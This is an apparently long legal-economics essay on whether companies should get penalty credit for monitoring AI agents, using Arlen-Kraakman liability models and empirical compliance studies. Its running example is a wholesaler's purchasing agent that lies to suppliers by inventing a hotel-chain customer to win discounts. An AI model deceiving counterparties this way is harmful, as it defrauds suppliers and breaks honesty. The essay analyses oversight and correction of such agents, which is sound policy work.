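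The date of assessment matters more for software than for staff. A developer may update the model behind the wholesaler's agent several times between the lie and the charging decision, and the wholesaler may change the agent's instructions in an afternoon. Prosecutors who see an excellent program in December may therefore learn little about the one that existed in June. Crediting later improvements gives the company a reason to fix the problem, but if those improvements reduce the penalty nearly as much as earlier precautions would, the company can save money by waiting until something goes wrong.

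Suppose the wholesaler checked every email about orders above $100,000 and none about smaller ones, and the hotel-chain order was for $90,000. If the failure-to-prevent offense covered AI agents, a British jury would have to decide whether that threshold was reasonable and then acquit or convict. An American judge who found the program inadequate would withhold all three points. The judge could still set the fine near the bottom of the range, because one factor the guidelines list is whether the company met some of the conditions for credit.

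## When credit makes a company watch its agents, and when it backfires

The earlier estimate of what credit is worth to the wholesaler held the chance of a penalty fixed at 5 percent a year. Monitoring changes that chance, because it may prevent some violations but leaves evidence of the rest, and a prosecutor can demand that evidence. A company that looks for violations can therefore pay more in penalties than one that doesn't.

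*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) traced this problem to strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it was. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) illustrates it with a securities firm deciding whether to record its brokers' phone calls. Suppose that without recordings, five brokers commit fraud and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Recordings deter two of the brokers but raise the chance of catching each of the other three to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of recording. Raising the fine does not help, because it raises the expected fines with and without recordings in the same proportion.

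Investigators can use a company's own records against it. In the US, they built a case against the investment firm Princeton Newport partly from its trading records and taped calls. An American company cannot withhold such records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, and its employees may report what they have seen.

The problem affects only some controls. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make a wrong harder or less profitable, from policing measures, which make punishment more likely. Many controls do both. Requiring approval for the agent's orders above $10,000 reduces the damage a lie can do and creates little new evidence, so strict liability already rewards the wholesaler for it. Searching old emails for lies creates evidence against the wholesaler, so strict liability may discourage the search.

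### How large the credit has to be

A company's expected yearly cost can be written as

*q* × *p* × *F* × (1 − *c*) + program cost

where *q* is the number of violations a year, *p* the chance that the authorities punish each one, *F* the penalty per violation and *c* the share of the penalty that credit removes. The figures below are illustrative. The penalty is $1 million per violation, and monitoring costs $200,000 a year. It reduces violations from ten to six but raises the chance of punishment from 10 to 40 percent.

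| Company's choice | Expected penalties ($ million) | Program cost ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Monitoring, no credit | 2.40 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| Monitoring, 60 percent credit | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Monitoring, two-thirds credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Monitoring, 90 percent credit | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Without credit, monitoring prevents four violations and costs the company an extra $1.6 million. Monitoring pays for itself only if credit removes at least two thirds of the penalty. The US sentencing formula can remove 60 percent for a compliance program alone, which is slightly too little, so a company that does this calculation would still choose not to monitor its agents.

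Credit and penalties have to be set together. Without credit, no penalty is high enough to make monitoring worth its cost to the company. With a 60 percent credit, monitoring would be worth its cost if the penalty were above $5 million per violation, because the program's fixed cost would then matter less.

Arlen and Kraakman describe setting the credit by dividing the fine by the factor by which monitoring raises the chance of punishment. Here monitoring makes punishment four times as likely, so the fine would fall to a quarter, a 75 percent credit. The company would expect to pay $100,000 per violation whether it monitored or not, and would gain from each violation it prevented. With monitoring, its total cost would be $800,000. To apply this rule, a court must estimate how much the monitoring increased detection. Arlen and Kraakman criticize the US sentencing formula for giving the same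 three points to a program that doubles the chance of detection and to one that multiplies it by ten.

### Why some penalty should remain

If a two-thirds credit is enough to persuade the company to monitor, a complete exemption would be more than enough. But Arlen and Kraakman oppose a complete exemption because a company that pays nothing for violations has no reason to limit the activity that causes them. A fully exempt wholesaler could double its agent's negotiations, and the lies told in them, without paying more in fines. Courts also cannot identify every useful precaution. They can check whether a company recorded calls, but they have trouble judging whether its bonuses encourage fraud. Keeping part of the penalty gives the company a reason to fix what a court would miss.

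Their solution, composite liability, sets a high penalty for companies that neglect their duties to monitor, investigate and report, and a lower but still substantial one for companies that fulfill them. The lower penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of punishment under good monitoring. In the securities example that chance is one in two, so if each wrong does $40,000 of harm, like the lie to the pan maker, the lower penalty is $80,000. A company that monitors would pay an average of $120,000 in penalties for three wrongs. If monitoring costs $20,000, its total cost is $140,000. A company that does not monitor expects to pay one full penalty, so that penalty must be at least $140,000.

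Composite liability also makes a company's threats to its staff believable. Employees often cannot see whether anyone reviews the recordings. Under strict liability, once the threat has frightened them, the company saves money by not carrying it out, and employees who understand this have less to fear. If the company loses its credit when it fails to review the recordings, employees have reason to believe it will review them.

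### Why a company would report what it finds

A company that detects a violation through monitoring still has to decide whether to tell the authorities. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a discount for reporting need not weaken deterrence. Violators who report pay a sum equal to the penalty they could otherwise expect on average. If they faced a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, they would pay $100,000. Breaking the law costs as much on average as before, but the authorities no longer have to investigate those who come forward. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount. The authorities must keep investigating people who don't report, or nobody would have a reason to report.

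If people who report a violation pay less than the expected penalty, they still report, but violations become cheaper. Offering a declination to every company that comes forward has this drawback, at least where the company could have prevented the offense.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but a company may have to pay for monitoring to find out. Once it has found a violation, whether it gains by reporting depends on the chance that the authorities would discover the violation anyway. Arlen and Kraakman calculate that a company that can halve its fine by reporting gains only if that chance is at least 50 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the discount must be at least 90 percent. The chance could easily be that low in the pan maker's case, because the pan maker may never learn that there was no hotel chain. Prompt self-reporting can earn a 90 percent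 discount under the US formula, though often not for a company with aggravating points.

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that reports also cost money to process. If the wholesaler sends the authorities every email its monitoring software flags, the authorities have to pay to sort the lies from the false alarms.

### When a paper program is cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that the authorities always recognize a real compliance program. Suppose instead that they wrongly refuse it the 90 percent credit one time in ten. The average reduction is then 81 percent, and the company's expected cost rises from $440,000 to $656,000, still well below the $1 million cost of doing nothing.

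A paper program might cost $20,000 for a policy, a training video and a dashboard that nobody reads. It doesn't prevent or detect any violations, so the company still has ten a year and a 10 percent chance of punishment for each. If the authorities mistake it for a real program half the time, the average penalty reduction is 45 percent and the expected cost is $570,000, which is $86,000 less than with real monitoring. If they make that mistake only 20 percent of the time, the expected cost rises to $840,000 and the real program is cheaper. The two cost the same when the paper program gets credit about 40 percent of the time.

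The paper program is cheaper, and it also keeps the chance of punishment low because the company doesn't learn of violations. Under the real program, expected penalties are $2.4 million before any credit, and most of the credit only offsets the added risk of punishment from what the program discovers.

If the authorities give credit to half of the programs that exist only on paper, offering credit is worse than offering none. The company commits as many violations as before, but its expected penalties fall from $1 million to $550,000. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) opposes exempting companies solely because they have adopted a program that appears effective, and argues that governments must reliably detect and punish most offenders.

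Sometimes a larger credit, rather than a smaller one, would lead the company to choose the real program. If the credit rose to 100 percent and the authorities made the same mistakes, the real program would cost the company $440,000 and the paper one $520,000. But the company would then pay nothing for violations whenever it received credit, and Arlen and Kraakman want some penalty to remain. The authorities can avoid this trade-off by getting better at recognizing paper programs.

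### Graded or all-or-nothing credit

In the simplest form of composite liability, the company gets the lower penalty only if it meets every duty. Arlen and Kraakman think this works when the duties are clear and the company can control whether it meets them. Otherwise, a company that expects to fail one duty may give up on the rest. If managers fear that staff will hide violations from them, for example, they may see no point in paying for monitoring.

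Small errors by the authorities can have the same effect. Suppose a diligent company meets all five of its duties, and the authorities recognize each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The company passes all five only 59 percent of the time, so a 90 percent credit that requires all five gives it an average reduction of 53 percent. That is below the two thirds it needs, and monitoring costs it about $1.32 million. If each duty earned a fifth of the credit separately, the same error rate would give an average reduction of 81 percent and a cost of $656,000, so monitoring would pay again.

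Graded credit also has a weakness, because some duties are easier to fake than others. If a paper program can reliably earn the credit for two of the five duties, say written rules and training, it costs $660,000, almost the same as the real program. If it can earn the credit for a third, it costs only $480,000. A graded system should therefore give little credit for documents and most of the credit for finding, stopping and reporting violations.

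Arlen and Kraakman also consider whether to reward a company for reporting in good faith or only for an actual report. Under the good-faith rule, a company that monitored well and found nothing gets the full reduction. This is fairer, but a company that did find something may pretend that it didn't. Rewarding only actual reports removes this incentive, but it can lead companies to spend too much on monitoring to find violations before the government does. The good-faith rule is more attractive if a court can reliably tell what the company knew. For a company with AI agents, whether a court can tell depends largely on whether the company's records show who saw an alert.

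The US Sentencing Guidelines combine the two approaches in a way that Arlen and Kraakman think gives up most of the benefits of each. A company can lose its credit for monitoring if it reports late, so one that fears a dispute over timing may decide not to monitor. They also objected that misconduct by senior managers automatically disqualified a company, although the Commission has since added an exception. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) still considered the reductions particularly inadequate for crimes by managers of large firms, where the company's own detection matters most.

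### Penalizing missing controls directly

The state could instead inspect companies and fine those that do not monitor their agents, whether or not anyone has committed a violation. Arlen and Kraakman expect that examining a program after an offense will usually be cheaper, because there is already a case to investigate. But they see a use for separate inspections when the penalty for an offense would bankrupt the company anyway. Such a company loses nothing more by having no program, so credit gives it no reason to adopt one.

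In the illustrative figures, monitoring without credit leaves a company $1.6 million worse off than not monitoring. If inspectors visit a quarter of companies each year, the fine for missing controls would have to exceed $6.4 million to close that gap. With a 60 percent credit, the gap falls to $160,000, and a fine of just over $640,000 would be enough. Combining credit with inspection fines therefore works better than using either alone.

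Direct penalties for missing controls are particularly useful for AI agents because they can give a company a reason to monitor even when nobody intended an agent's fraud and the company faces no penalty that credit could reduce. Without a direct penalty, the company in that case would save $200,000 a year by not monitoring. A one-in-four chance each year of an $800,000 fine would cancel that saving, and a higher fine would make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring. But the legislature would have to define the required controls in advance, and inspectors can mistake a program that exists only on paper for a real one as easily as prosecutors can.

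Another option is to stop the authorities from using a company's own findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had protected companies' environmental audits in this way. Arlen and Kraakman object that the protection often shields the guilty employees too, and gives the company no positive reason to audit. If the wrongdoing involved an AI agent's lies, the protection would benefit a manager who tolerated them, though not the agent itself.

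### When the vendor controls the evidence

The wholesaler can monitor only what its agent's supplier allows it to see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) models this relationship. A vendor first decides how open to auditing its AI system will be and how much to spend on making it safer. The deployer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, the authorities can act only if there is usable evidence, and both openness and monitoring make that more likely.

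Openness helps the vendor make the sale, but only up to the minimum that buyers require. The vendor stops there because more openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. The deployer monitors because evidence can help it recover some of its losses. Once the deployer has built its business around the system, switching is expensive and its threats to leave are weaker, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on safety. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

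In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and the best policy would eliminate it. When switching is very costly and there are no independent audits, the vendor lowers the chance only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero, and the deployer then stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. Burnat and Davidson also show that mandatory incident reports and liability tied directly to harm would make the vendor spend more on safety.

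The model points to a risk in giving deployers credit for buying a system with the right documents. Vendors would supply those documents, and deployers might be no better able to detect violations than before. The model has only one vendor and no compliance credit, however, and its numbers are not estimates of real effects. The wholesaler has most leverage before it signs the contract, so credit could reasonably depend on whether it asked then for access to the agent's records and a practical way to change vendors. Independent audits would help only if the auditors had real access. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they examine can share an interest in merely appearing rigorous.

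### When the wrongdoer is software

The brokers Arlen and Kraakman describe commit less fraud when the firm records their calls, because they fear getting caught. The threat of a fine or dismissal doesn't deter an AI agent, although the agent may behave differently if its instructions mention monitoring. Monitoring therefore reduces an agent's violations only if someone or something acts on the results, by blocking a message, changing the instructions or taking the agent out of service.

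If the company only records what the agent does, the number of violations stays at ten while the chance of punishment rises to 40 percent. Without credit, the company's expected cost is $4.2 million, and credit would have to remove 80 percent of the penalty to make recording worthwhile for the company. Society would get better evidence for that money, but the number of violations would not fall.

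Correcting an AI agent can be much more effective than correcting staff. Dismissing one dishonest buyer may leave others, whereas one change to the agent's instructions can stop the same lie in every negotiation. If monitoring and correction reduced violations from ten to two, the company would expect $800,000 in penalties and spend $200,000 on the program. Even without credit, that $1 million total equals the cost of not monitoring. With fewer than two violations, monitoring would save the company money even without credit. Arlen and Kraakman recognize this possibility with human wrongdoers too, noting that strict liability can be enough to make a company monitor if detection also stops the offender from doing it again.

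Credit may therefore be less necessary for checks that stop an agent's violations than for reporting past ones. Suppose the wholesaler discovers eight past lies and corrects the instruction that led to them. It benefits from the correction whether or not it tells anyone. If the penalty is $1 million per lie and reporting earns a 90 percent reduction, the company pays $800,000 if it reports. If it thinks the authorities have a 5 percent chance of discovering the lies themselves, it would expect to pay only $400,000 on average by keeping quiet, so it may still have good reason not to report even if it monitors and corrects its agent well.

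Reporting an agent also has different benefits from reporting an employee. When a company reports a dishonest employee, prosecutors can punish that person, which helps deter others. Reporting an agent lets the suppliers claim compensation for their losses and can warn other companies that use the same model, but it doesn't deter other agents.

The people who choose the agent's goals and permissions can still be deterred. Arlen and Kraakman point out that bonuses based on short-term profit encourage misconduct, and that courts struggle to tell a harmful bonus plan from a legitimate one. Courts would have the same difficulty with the purchasing manager, whose bonus depends on this quarter's discounts and so gives him or her a reason to leave a lying agent alone. An effective penalty or credit would have to matter to that manager as well as to the company.

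## Whether credit has improved corporate conduct

U.S. federal courts almost never give a company credit for its compliance program. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organizations sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021. Only 11 received the three-point reduction for an effective program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has recorded two more, one in 2023 and one in 2025. It found none for 2022 in *Organizational Offenders* and none for 2024 in *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations*.

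| Fiscal years | Organizations sentenced | Fine formula applied | Program credit given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2021 | 4,946 | 2,421 | 11 |
| 2022 | 99 | 35 | 0 |
| 2023 | 113 | 45 | 1 |
| 2024 | 80 | 31 | 0 |
| 2025 | 110 | 36 | 1 |
| Total | 5,348 | 2,568 | 13 |

About one organization in 410 has received the credit. But the credit exists only within the fine formula, which excludes environmental crimes and companies that cannot pay, so the fairer figure is 13 out of 2,568, or about one in 200.

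Seventy percent of the organizations in the 30-year count had fewer than 50 employees, and about 90 percent had no compliance program. In 58 percent of the cases under the formula, judges added points because someone in authority had taken part in the offense or tolerated it. Such involvement often disqualifies a company from the credit.

Grilli and colleagues examined the 11 companies that received the credit. Six had fewer than 50 employees, and ten were privately owned. Seven received the credit even though people in authority had been involved in the offense, probably because small companies are allowed to argue that their program was effective anyway. Nine cooperated fully with the investigation, but none had reported its own offense. The court records do not describe the programs in enough detail to show why the judges found them effective.

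Compliance programs have since become much more common among convicted companies. Fewer than 20 percent had one in any year before 2018, but 58 percent did in 2021. But over the next four years, courts gave credit for a program to only two of the 147 organizations to which they applied the sentencing formula. Some of the programs may have been poor, and companies may have built some of them after the offense, which prosecutors reward but the formula does not.

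Even a company that received the credit would often save little. The median fine over the 30 years was $100,000, so a 60 percent reduction would save $60,000, slightly more than the $50,000 annual cost of monitoring in the wholesaler's example. But the average fine was over $9 million, so a few very large fines must account for most of the total. The credit could have saved the companies that paid those fines a great deal.

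### Why convicted companies are a biased sample

The share of companies with good programs may be higher than the one in 200 these figures suggest. Prosecutors also give credit for good programs, so companies that have them may never reach a judge. The U.S. Sentencing Commission collects no data on deferred prosecution agreements or agreements not to prosecute, so its count omits companies that received credit at that stage.

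Suppose 1,000 companies commit offenses, and half of them have effective programs. Prosecutors spare 98 percent of the companies with programs and 60 percent of the others. The courts convict 10 companies with effective programs and 200 without. Fewer than 5 percent of the convicted companies have an effective program, although half of the offenders do. The programs in this example prevent no offenses, since both groups offend equally often.

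Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective program may contribute to criminal prosecutions. This may well be true even if programs have no effect on how many companies offend, because it concerns only which offenders end up in court. That selection may also explain why none of the 11 credited companies had reported its own offense, since a company whose program found the offense early enough to report it had a good chance of avoiding sentencing.

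The number of cases brought is also a poor measure of conduct. Coglianese, in *Building Better Compliance*, points out that a year without enforcement could mean that every company obeyed the law or that every company ignored it. Enforcement also changes from one administration to the next for reasons unrelated to corporate conduct. He praises Lund and Sarin, who looked for other evidence of corporate crime in banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumers' complaints about financial companies and whistleblowers' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But these reports can increase simply because people become more willing to complain.

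### Whether compliance programs reduce violations

Better evidence requires comparing how companies behave and separately testing three claims that supporters of credit often conflate: that compliance programs reduce violations, that the prospect of credit leads companies to adopt programs, and that programs adopted to earn credit reduce violations. A program that works well at a company that wanted one anyway might achieve little at a company that only wanted a smaller fine.

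The study that tested the American guidelines most directly found no benefit. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' compliance measures with their records of workplace safety violations over time. Krawiec (2003) reports in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that the measures matched the guidelines' recommendations almost completely and had no effect on violations. The one robust result was that companies with more of the recommended measures had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues speculated that some companies used their programs to hide managers' involvement or to reduce their liability.

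The same correlation would appear if companies with serious safety problems built programs in response. A general ethics program may also do little about a missing guardrail. The study counted only violations that inspectors found, and it left out one recommended measure, making a specific person responsible for the program, which other research suggests may be among the more useful.

Krawiec found only two other large studies that tested such programs systematically, and neither found that they deterred violations. One of them, by Mathews, compared the conduct codes of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. The companies wrote these codes long before the sentencing guidelines existed, so efforts to earn credit cannot explain the result.

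Codes of ethics on their own seem to do very little. In a study that Krawiec describes, Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. Most said their company's code had not changed their behavior, and some had never looked at it. Employees may not recognize what influences them, so the interviews do not prove that codes are useless. But the interviews give a court little reason to reduce a fine because the company has a code.

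Later research is somewhat more favorable. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review by Coglianese and Nash, covers the systems companies use to identify their legal duties, assign responsibility for them and correct failures. In several industries, companies with such systems had fewer violations or managed their risks better, but the improvements were modest. Coglianese and Nash also thought a large organization needs the right culture and managers with the right attitudes, as well as a system.

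An Australian survey supports the same conclusion. Parker and Nielsen, in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, asked 999 of the country's largest businesses what they had done to comply with competition and consumer law. Many had introduced only parts of a compliance system, often for show. In a 2009 article, *Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?*, Parker and Nielsen used the survey to examine whether companies with formal systems managed compliance better in practice. They found that the systems made some difference, but that managers' values and the resources they committed mattered too. Because the companies reported on both their systems and their own behavior, managers who exaggerated one may well have exaggerated the other.

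In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly examined which corporate diversity measures work. They combined a survey of 708 American workplaces with the reports those workplaces had filed with the government between 1971 and 2002 on the race and sex of their employees. They then checked whether the share of women and Black people in management changed after a workplace introduced a particular measure. Measures that made someone responsible for results, such as a diversity manager or a task force, produced the broadest increases. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity were the least effective.

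The share of women and Black people in management doesn't measure legal violations, and a company that appoints a diversity manager may already have decided to change. Still, the figures come from records filed every year, so they are more reliable than a survey of opinions. The result is also relevant to McKendall's study, which left out the recommended measure of assigning responsibility to a particular person.

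Healy and Serafeim (2016), in *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, studied 480 corporations that the campaign group Transparency International had rated on the anticorruption measures they disclosed. They estimated each company's expected rating from its industry, countries of operation, governance and exposure to enforcement. Companies rated lower than expected later faced more media allegations of corruption. Their sales also grew faster, but in the most corrupt regions that growth came with falling profitability, so it added almost nothing to the companies' value. Healy and Serafeim concluded that the disclosures usually reflected real effort.

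A company that discloses little may also attract more suspicion from journalists, and an allegation does not prove bribery. But the low scorers' sales grew as one would expect if they had paid bribes, which makes these ratings harder to dismiss as empty talk.

Some practitioners think it is pointless to ask whether compliance works. In *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance*, Kaplan quotes Joe Murphy, a lawyer who helped develop the ideas behind the guidelines, as answering skeptics by asking "does management work?" The argument is that a company needs management methods to obey the law, just as it does to sell its products. This is a fair defense of having a program, but a weak one for rewarding everything companies put in it, since Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly were able to distinguish useful measures from useless ones.

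### Whether credit leads companies to adopt programs

Compliance programs spread after 1991. Judge Diana Murphy, then chair of the Sentencing Commission, wrote that the guidelines had encouraged far-reaching programs and created a new occupation of advising companies on them (Murphy (2002), in *Promoting Compliance and Ethics*). An advisory group reached a similar conclusion in 2003. By then more than 90 percent of the 500 largest American companies reported having some kind of ethics code, according to Krawiec.

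The sentencing credit was one of several possible reasons companies built compliance programs. In 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency began reducing penalties for companies that found and disclosed their own violations. The Justice Department told prosecutors to consider compliance programs in 1999, and the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a similar policy in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to report on their financial controls and disclose whether they had a code of ethics for senior financial officers. A company that built a program in 2003 may not have considered the sentencing credit. Since so few companies received the credit, its indirect influence on prosecutors and regulators probably mattered more than the reduced penalties themselves.

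The best evidence that leniency changes what companies do comes from environmental law. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can reduce the penalty for a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can waive the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation if the company found it through a systematic audit or compliance system, or cut that part by 75 percent if the company found it some other way. It can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the law.

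In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had legal immunity for the violations they disclosed. The immunity result is close to a test of credit, because only some states had passed immunity laws. Both results fit the calculation in the earlier example, in which a company reports only if leniency is generous and the authorities might find out anyway. However, those states may have differed from the others in other ways, and the study measured reporting, which can increase without any decrease in pollution.

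Penalties and inspections seem to have a less predictable effect on whether companies build a whole compliance system. Parker and Nielsen found that Australian businesses that had faced enforcement action had introduced more parts of such a system. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance* tested which expected costs and benefits affected Australian companies' systems, just before the country raised its penalties for cartels. It criticizes the decision to rely on larger penalties. If managers do not think about compliance in terms of expected costs, reducing the expected fine will not influence them much either.

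### Whether programs adopted for credit work

Responsible Care illustrates what can happen when companies adopt a program mainly for its effect on others. The American chemical industry introduced it after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow environmental and safety principles. For years nobody outside the companies checked whether they did, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

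King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using the government's inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox adjusted for many differences between the companies, but an unobserved factor, such as pressure from neighbors, may have affected both whether companies joined and how much they polluted. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used matched comparisons over a longer period and estimated that membership raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent.

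Responsible Care offered a better reputation and perhaps less regulation, not a lower fine, so it doesn't directly test compliance credit. Compliance credit carries a similar danger, though, because Responsible Care's members received the benefit for promising to improve. Binding rules have a better record. Coglianese cites research in which some contaminated discharges fell by 80 to 90 percent, mainly in response to regulation rather than pressure from communities or activists.

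*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) came closer to the question of credit. It examined which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to police themselves from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep them if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

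A company facing a prosecutor makes its promises under this kind of threat. The finding is therefore a reason not to give generous credit for programs that companies build after an offense, and to give more to companies that already had a program. However, a company with a poor record might have failed without any threat, and a study of past behavior can't completely separate the two explanations.

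Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) gives the most encouraging evidence for credit. They found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. These facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators who inspect a plant less often will record fewer violations, so the environmental results are more convincing than the compliance record. The facilities were volunteers, however, and a plant manager who had already decided to clean up would have good reason to disclose the old violations first.

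These results suggest that the effect of credit depends on what a company must do to earn it. The facilities in the 2011 study had to find a violation, report it to the government and correct it, while members of Responsible Care only had to make a promise. A company can easily make an insincere promise, but one that discloses a violation gives the authorities information they can check and use.

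A compliance program designed to limit a company's liability can also teach employees to hide misconduct. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (Haugh 2017) describes Intel, whose antitrust program many considered a national model. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2009 over payments to computer makers and quoted messages in which executives told colleagues to be careful what they wrote and to delete a message after reading it. According to the complaint, the program's effect was "to school Intel executives in cover-up, rather than compliance." Intel settled in 2012 without admitting wrongdoing.

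Haugh argues that a program modeled on criminal enforcement cannot fully succeed, because employees come to see it as policing and find it easier to justify evading it. The Intel case shows how a company might train its staff to leave less evidence, which would lower its chance of punishment without reducing violations. But it is only one example, and the attorney general had an interest in making the program look bad. Stucke, in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*, finds that corporate crime and ineffective compliance have persisted despite the incentive in the guidelines.

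Companies often have little basis for knowing whether their compliance programs work. Garrett and Mitchell (2021), in *Testing Compliance*, describe a "hope-based" approach in which companies and the authorities that oversee them habitually assume that a program is effective. By not testing its program, a company avoids the risk of producing evidence of failure and can sincerely tell a prosecutor that it knows of no problem. Credit for having a program strengthens the assumption that it works unless the authorities also ask for test results.

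### Why changes in the law have not settled the question

A reform that gives credit to some companies and not to others could provide better evidence. *Bribes and Firm Value* (Zeume, 2017) used the passage of the UK Bribery Act in this way. British companies with business in very corrupt regions lost stock market value when the Act passed. Afterward, they expanded less and their sales grew more slowly in those regions. Some of them had probably relied on bribes and now used fewer. But Parliament created the offense and the defense of adequate procedures together, so the results do not show whether companies responded to the threat of conviction or to the reward for good procedures.

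Britain's newer offense of failing to prevent fraud has the same problem, although its size limits would allow a more precise comparison. Researchers could see whether fraud complaints fell more after September 2025 at companies just large enough to be covered than at companies just below the limit. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of the offense and the defense.

To isolate the effect of credit, a government would have to change the credit without changing the underlying liability. The US Antitrust Division did this in July 2019, when it began considering compliance programs in its charging decisions, and Germany did it in 2021. Both changes concerned cartels, which often stay hidden for years, so a fall in the number discovered could mean that programs had prevented some or that companies had become better at hiding them. A legislature that created credit for controls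 on AI agents could introduce it first in one industry or for one size of company, and require eligible and ineligible companies to report complaints from suppliers and customers in the same way.

### Which results carry over to AI agents

The results about companies' own decisions should apply to deployers with little change. A wholesaler that promises to monitor its agent has the same reasons to keep or break the promise as a factory that promises to monitor its emissions. Short and Toffel's work suggests that the wholesaler will be more likely to follow through if a regulator inspects it and its competitors. King and Lenox's findings give reason to doubt that an industry code on AI agents would achieve much if members could ignore it and keep their membership.

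The finding that responsibility matters more than training probably also applies here. A named manager who must explain each quarter how many false claims the agent made is in much the same position as the diversity managers Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied. The wholesaler's purchasing manager is a poor choice for this role because their bonus depends on the discounts the false claims help win.

Results about how employees respond to rules are much less useful for predicting how AI agents will behave. Diversity training sometimes fails because participants resent it, and ethics codes fail partly because people do not read them. An AI agent receives its instructions each time it works and does not resent them. An instruction such as "do not invent customers" may still fail, because the agent may misapply it or give more weight to the goal of a low price. The human studies provide no estimate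 of how often this will happen.

Research on why people offend does not apply directly to the agent either. Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, treat corporate crime as a decision that managers base on both ethical reasoning and expected costs and benefits. This may help explain why a purchasing manager does not intervene when an agent lies, but not the agent's choice of words. Haugh's concern that employees will see compliance as hostile policing also applies only to the people around the agent.

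AI agents make it much easier to find out whether a control works. The wholesaler can run its agent through 2,000 simulated negotiations and apply a check on outgoing emails in a randomly chosen half. If 50 false claims reach the supplier without the check and 5 do with it, the check probably caused the difference, because nothing else separated the two groups. No study of corporate compliance programs has evidence of that quality. McKendall and colleagues, for example, could not test the same company with and without an ethics program. However, the agent may behave differently with real suppliers than in a simulation.

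Such a test measures how well the control works, but not what the company does with the results. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring alerted the staff on call, but they let the test continue. Deployers will respond differently to such alerts, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that their past behavior helps predict how. If the wholesaler ignored two suppliers' complaints in the spring and installed monitoring only after a regulator called in the summer, its good test results are weak evidence that anyone will stop the next suspicious order.

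## What the law already credits in the handling of AI

On December 3, 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It is the closest thing American law has to a rule on compliance credit for AI agents. Texas has a narrow statutory defense for companies that discover their own violations, and the European Union's AI Act lets regulators consider a company's precautions when they set a fine. None of these gives a company a fixed reduction in penalties for supervising its agents well.

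### The status of the memorandum

Blanche addressed the memo to the heads of all the department's components and every US attorney. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo supplements the Justice Manual's section on corporate compliance programs and the Criminal Division's evaluation guide, whose questions about AI date from 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* traces those questions to March 2024, when Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that prosecutors would consider how companies reduce the risk of misusing AI. The memo extends that inquiry to prosecutors outside the Criminal Division.

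The memo creates no new legal obligations, and a company may choose its own technology, testing methods, records and compliance structure. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Blanche also says the department has no role as a "general regulator" of AI. The memo matters once prosecutors are investigating a company and have to decide how to treat the company. The department's task force on the subject may revise the memo as the technology changes, and it is too new for any case to show how prosecutors will apply it.

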